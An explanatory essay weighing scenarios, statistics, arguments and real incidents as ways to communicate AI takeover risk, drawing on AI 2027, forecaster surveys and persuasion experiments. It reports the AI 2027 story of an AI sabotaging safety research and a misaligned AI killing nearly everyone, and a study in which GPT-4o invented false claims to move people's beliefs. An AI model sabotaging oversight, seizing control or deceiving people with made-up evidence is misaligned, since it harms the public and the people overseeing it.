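Writers can't apply the advice for a leaflet on strokes unchanged to an AI takeover, because a takeover has never happened and so has no base rate. The lack of a past takeover doesn't show that the risk is zero, because the warnings are mostly about systems more capable than today's.

An argument also differs from a statistic, because it gives reasons for a conclusion and may contain no numbers. Even if statistics had been more persuasive than stories in every experiment, it wouldn't follow that arguments are too.

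### How AI risk messages fit the tested categories

The best-known takeover scenario is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which a small team led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems speed up AI research until they surpass humans at everything. In the darker of its two endings, the systems kill nearly everyone with a bioweapon in 2030, as co-author Eli Lifland explains on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026).

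Narrative evidence is the closest category to *AI 2027* that researchers have tested, but most of the anecdotes in those experiments reported something that had supposedly happened, while *AI 2027* describes an invented future. Its main actors are companies and governments, so we can infer little about it from the research on single victims.

A real incident fits the categories better. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss Adam Raine, a minor whose suicide led to a lawsuit and to news stories about the dangers of chatbots. His case is an exemplar, like a carjacking victim in a magazine article. However, the carjacking experiment used deaths to change estimates of how often carjackings are fatal, whereas a campaigner who uses Raine's death to warn of an AI takeover asks readers to generalise to a very different kind of event.

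An expert survey figure summarizes opinions, even though it looks like a statistic. The forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit, held a workshop on AI risk and policy with about 20 participants. Metaculus and FLI report the median forecast for each question, which on average came from only five or six people. If such a median were 8%, it wouldn't mean that 80 out of 1,000 cases had ended in catastrophe, the way an 8% stroke rate means that 80 out of 1,000 patients had a stroke. Asking 1,000 forecasters instead of six would show more precisely what forecasters think, but it wouldn't add any observed catastrophes. Such figures are closer to what Hornikx called expert evidence, which he couldn't rank because there were too few studies.

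The fourth kind of message is a chain of premises. For instance, a writer might argue that companies will build AI that surpasses people at every mental task, that they won't be able to check its goals, and that an AI with the wrong goals would take control. Such an argument most resembles the causal explanation in Hoeken's article about the cultural centre, and that explanation was less convincing than figures. But Hoeken could cite figures about existing centres, and a writer on AI takeover has no such figures.

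Readers can examine an argument one premise at a time. If they give the three premises probabilities of 80%, 60% and 50%, each assuming that the earlier ones are true, the conclusion has a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 24%. A reader who gives the last premise only 10% can see that the conclusion's probability falls to about 5%. A scenario relies on similar premises but usually doesn't set them out separately.

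### The case for concrete scenarios

Lifland told AXRP that many people said some kind of takeover could happen but weren't "gaming out what that would actually look like". He thinks a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument, and that people are more likely to finish it. A scenario also gives critics something definite to dispute. Scott Alexander, who rewrote AI 2027 to make it more engaging, said in *Introducing AI 2027* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that he hoped it would make a short timeline feel plausible or at least get people "talking specifics about why they disagree".

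The team also thinks that writing a scenario exposes gaps in the writer's own thinking. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gives an example from a later story, in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development. While drafting it, the team realised that neither country could easily verify that the other had stopped, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist, so they added a crash programme to the story to develop it. Someone who had only written "the two countries should agree to pause" might never have noticed the problem.

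This is a good reason for a policy researcher to write scenarios, but it doesn't show that reading them persuades anyone. The team has since also used the format to recommend a policy. Lawfare describes its follow-up, *AI 2040: Plan A*, as a pathway to delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans).

### The case for arguments

Eight years before *AI 2027*, Alexander defended argument over storytelling in Slate Star Codex's *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017). He was answering journalists who thought that facts had failed and that compelling narratives might do better. He replied that a health agency can make a moving documentary about a smoker with lung cancer, but a tobacco company can make one about a man whose cancer came from asbestos and who was saved by research the company funded. He expected both films to be convincing if their makers were equally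 skilled, whatever the facts.

Alexander called logical debate an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for the side that is right, which can present better evidence if people are honest, intelligent and willing to listen. He conceded that such debate is slow, wins only partial victories and doesn't scale. But he thought people had mostly given up on it without trying, since few political arguments involve two people who both want to be there and have no audience to impress.

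His evidence was informal. After he published a case against voting for Donald Trump, several Trump supporters wrote that it had shifted some of their views but not their vote. People who comment on a blog they already read are unusually willing to consider its arguments, so a campaign could expect to shift strangers' views less.

### The case for familiar harms and real incidents

Trippenbach and colleagues want the public to pressure politicians. They think campaigners should start with things people already worry about, such as their jobs and their children. In their survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, people ranked AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment, but 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. In their view, campaigning on those concerns can make AI a more important political issue, and so create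 demand for laws that also reduce the larger risks.

Two of their own findings weaken this case. Around 60% of people in various polls also say they are concerned about losing control of AI, so people worry about catastrophic harms about as much as familiar ones. Focus group participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

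The strategy also works only if laws about familiar harms help with unfamiliar ones. A law that creates a strong regulator with access to AI companies' systems might help, but one that only restricts children's use of chatbots would do little to stop a company from losing control of a system it uses internally.

Campaigners warning about a catastrophe can also use real incidents to show that something has already gone wrong. Trippenbach and colleagues think stories of demonstrated harm can make AI a more prominent issue "regardless of how common they may be", though they acknowledge that Raine's death may lead people to overestimate how common such deaths are. They also credit *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, with influencing public opinion. They argue that it worked partly because viewers knew about Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many had lived through the bombing of other cities.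 If so, a takeover scenario might be more persuasive when it builds on incidents that readers recognise, such as the Hugging Face attack that seemed to impress Engagious' focus groups.

### Where the positions part

The positions differ partly because they have different aims. *AI 2027* describes its goal as "predictive accuracy" and says it isn't a recommendation, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues want people to sign petitions and contact their representatives. They point out that the attention *AI 2027* received doesn't automatically lead to action. That is a fair criticism of it as a campaign, but a forecast can be accurate even if no one acts on it.

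A message that raises concern can also make beliefs less accurate. Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe is 10%, and a message raises a reader's estimate from 20% to 40%. Researchers measuring concern would count the message as a success, although her estimate is now three times as far from the truth. Nobody knows the true chance of an AI takeover, so researchers can check only whether readers understand the reasons and the uncertainty.

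If statistics change beliefs more and stories change intentions more, someone who wants to collect signatures has a better reason to tell a story than someone who wants to explain the risk. But the experiments that found this pattern tested health messages that used statistics, not step-by-step arguments.

The best message also depends on whether the audience is already interested. In a footnote, Trippenbach and colleagues observe that early warnings of mortal danger moved people in the AI safety community, and suggest that these people are unusual in this. If a warning of extinction persuades two people in every hundred, and those two design the next campaign, they may overestimate its effect because they remember that it worked on them and may never meet the other 98.

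An interested reader may be willing to spend an hour on a scenario, but AI Futures Project accepts that a busy policymaker needs a short list of ideas instead. Lifland thinks that people who became interested in AI safety through *AI 2027* probably have a clearer picture of the threat than those who came to it in other ways. This is only his impression, and people who finish a long scenario may have been more curious to begin with.

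How long the effect has to last also depends on the aim. A petition needs a reader's support for a few minutes, while a campaign for a new law may need it for years. The product-review experiment suggests that the effect of a story would outlast that of a bare number, at least until the next day. It would not necessarily outlast the effect of an argument whose conclusion the reader has accepted.

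A scenario with dates can also turn out to be wrong while people still remember it. At publication, 2027 was the team's most likely year for AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly everything, but their median estimates were later. Astral Codex Ten suggested reading the story as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario". On that reading, there was about an 80% chance that events would move more slowly than in the story.

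Many readers focused on the date anyway, and some were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the authors' median. In November 2025, the team added a note to the website saying they didn't know when such AI would arrive. Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to about 2030, although he thought recent progress might bring the team's forecasts forward a little. Kokotajlo still saw about a 20% chance that it would arrive by the end of 2027.

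In an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo predicted that 2027 would be "a mess", with many people criticising the team for whatever it had got wrong. He also thinks that people who know the field should write forecasts down so that others can hold them to account. A campaign that gives a date risks readers treating a missed date as a refutation of the whole warning. If superhuman AI doesn't arrive in 2027, that would be little evidence of whether companies could control it in 2032, but a reader who remembers mainly the title might not separate the two claims.

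One remedy is to publish several different scenarios, though many people who would read one won't read five. The Centre for Future Generations published five, ranging from a new slump in AI to an explosive increase in its capabilities. Kokotajlo also wants a branching set of scenarios, so that no single one looks certain. But his team's contest for alternatives attracted only about 15 entries, most of them poor.

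### Whether persuasion is the right test

When Ward's team posted its finding that stories about individuals raised concern slightly more, it suggested replacing a well-known thought experiment with something easier to picture. In the thought experiment, someone asks an AI to copy a strawberry exactly, down to its cells. The replacement explained that AI systems could earn money, buy more hardware and soon number in the billions. A commenter objected that the strawberry example was meant to show why a technical problem is hard, not to raise concern, so readers of the replacement would learn something else.

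The same commenter had no objection to vivid writing, as long as it is technically valid and gives people a correct understanding. By that standard, concern is a useful measure but a poor goal in itself. Ward's team had said that it wasn't judging whether more concern is good, and that vividness can go too far, as the television series *Chernobyl* may have done with nuclear power.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent voice warning of AI catastrophe, made a related objection in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. People who hear about advanced AI often bring up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. He argues that they treat the films like historical cases, as if the events had happened on another planet, even though they don't believe the films are true. They ask whether the future will resemble the film without first asking why that possibility deserves more attention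 than countless others.

Kokotajlo agrees that most fiction is dangerous to learn from, because its writers aim to entertain or to prove a point. But he says *AI 2027* was an attempt to predict, informed by trends, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. That answers Yudkowsky's complaint about Hollywood but not his point that stories leave out probabilities. A writer has to choose one weapon for a character, and can't give them a sword with a probability of 30% and a crowbar with a probability of 20%.

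*AI 2027* has the same limitation. Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that AI systems would develop the particular goals they have in the story. In its darker ending, a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with people's) kills nearly everyone, but he puts the chance that such an AI would kill everyone at less than 50%. Each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true. If ten details each have an 80% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

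Arguments don't necessarily lead people to the truth either. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The table shows how far belief moved on a scale from 0 to 100, and what share of the model's main checkable claims were false.

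| Version of GPT-4o | Belief after arguments for the theory | Belief after arguments against it | False claims, for | False claims, against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

When the model wasn't told to be accurate, its arguments for a theory raised belief about as much as its arguments against one lowered it. In the first experiment, people rated the arguments for the theories as stronger. But large changes in belief were more common among those who heard the case against a theory, 16% of whom changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one. When the model was told to be accurate, its arguments against the theories worked more than twice as well as its arguments for them.

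This is consistent with Alexander's view, since he claimed only that truth has an advantage under good conditions. Conditions are bad when people talk to a model that invents evidence and nobody is there to challenge it. But the finding does show that a message doesn't deserve more trust just because it consists of reasons and apparent facts. In the two experiments without the accuracy instruction, a later conversation in which the model corrected its false claims reduced belief to below its starting level. Costello and colleagues didn't test stories, which might survive a correction better, as they did in Musolff and colleagues' experiments.

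Accurate statements can mislead if a writer selects them to give a false impression. Alexander mentions tobacco companies that paid for sound research into other causes of disease to draw attention away from smoking.

The best defense of stories is that a faithful one can help people understand how something might happen. People can easily accept that competition makes AI companies less careful without understanding why. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain finds signs that its AI is sabotaging safety research. A Chinese rival is only a few months behind, and a committee has to vote on whether to slow down. A reader can see why sensible people might vote to continue, and can then ask whether real companies would face the same choice.

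But readers can draw the wrong lesson even from a faithful story. In the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes to slow down, and a few months are enough to make the AI safe. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried to write a good ending that would still work if safety took longer, but couldn't find one that seemed realistic. The team thinks the characters in the published ending needed luck, but a reader could easily conclude that a pause of a few months would be enough.
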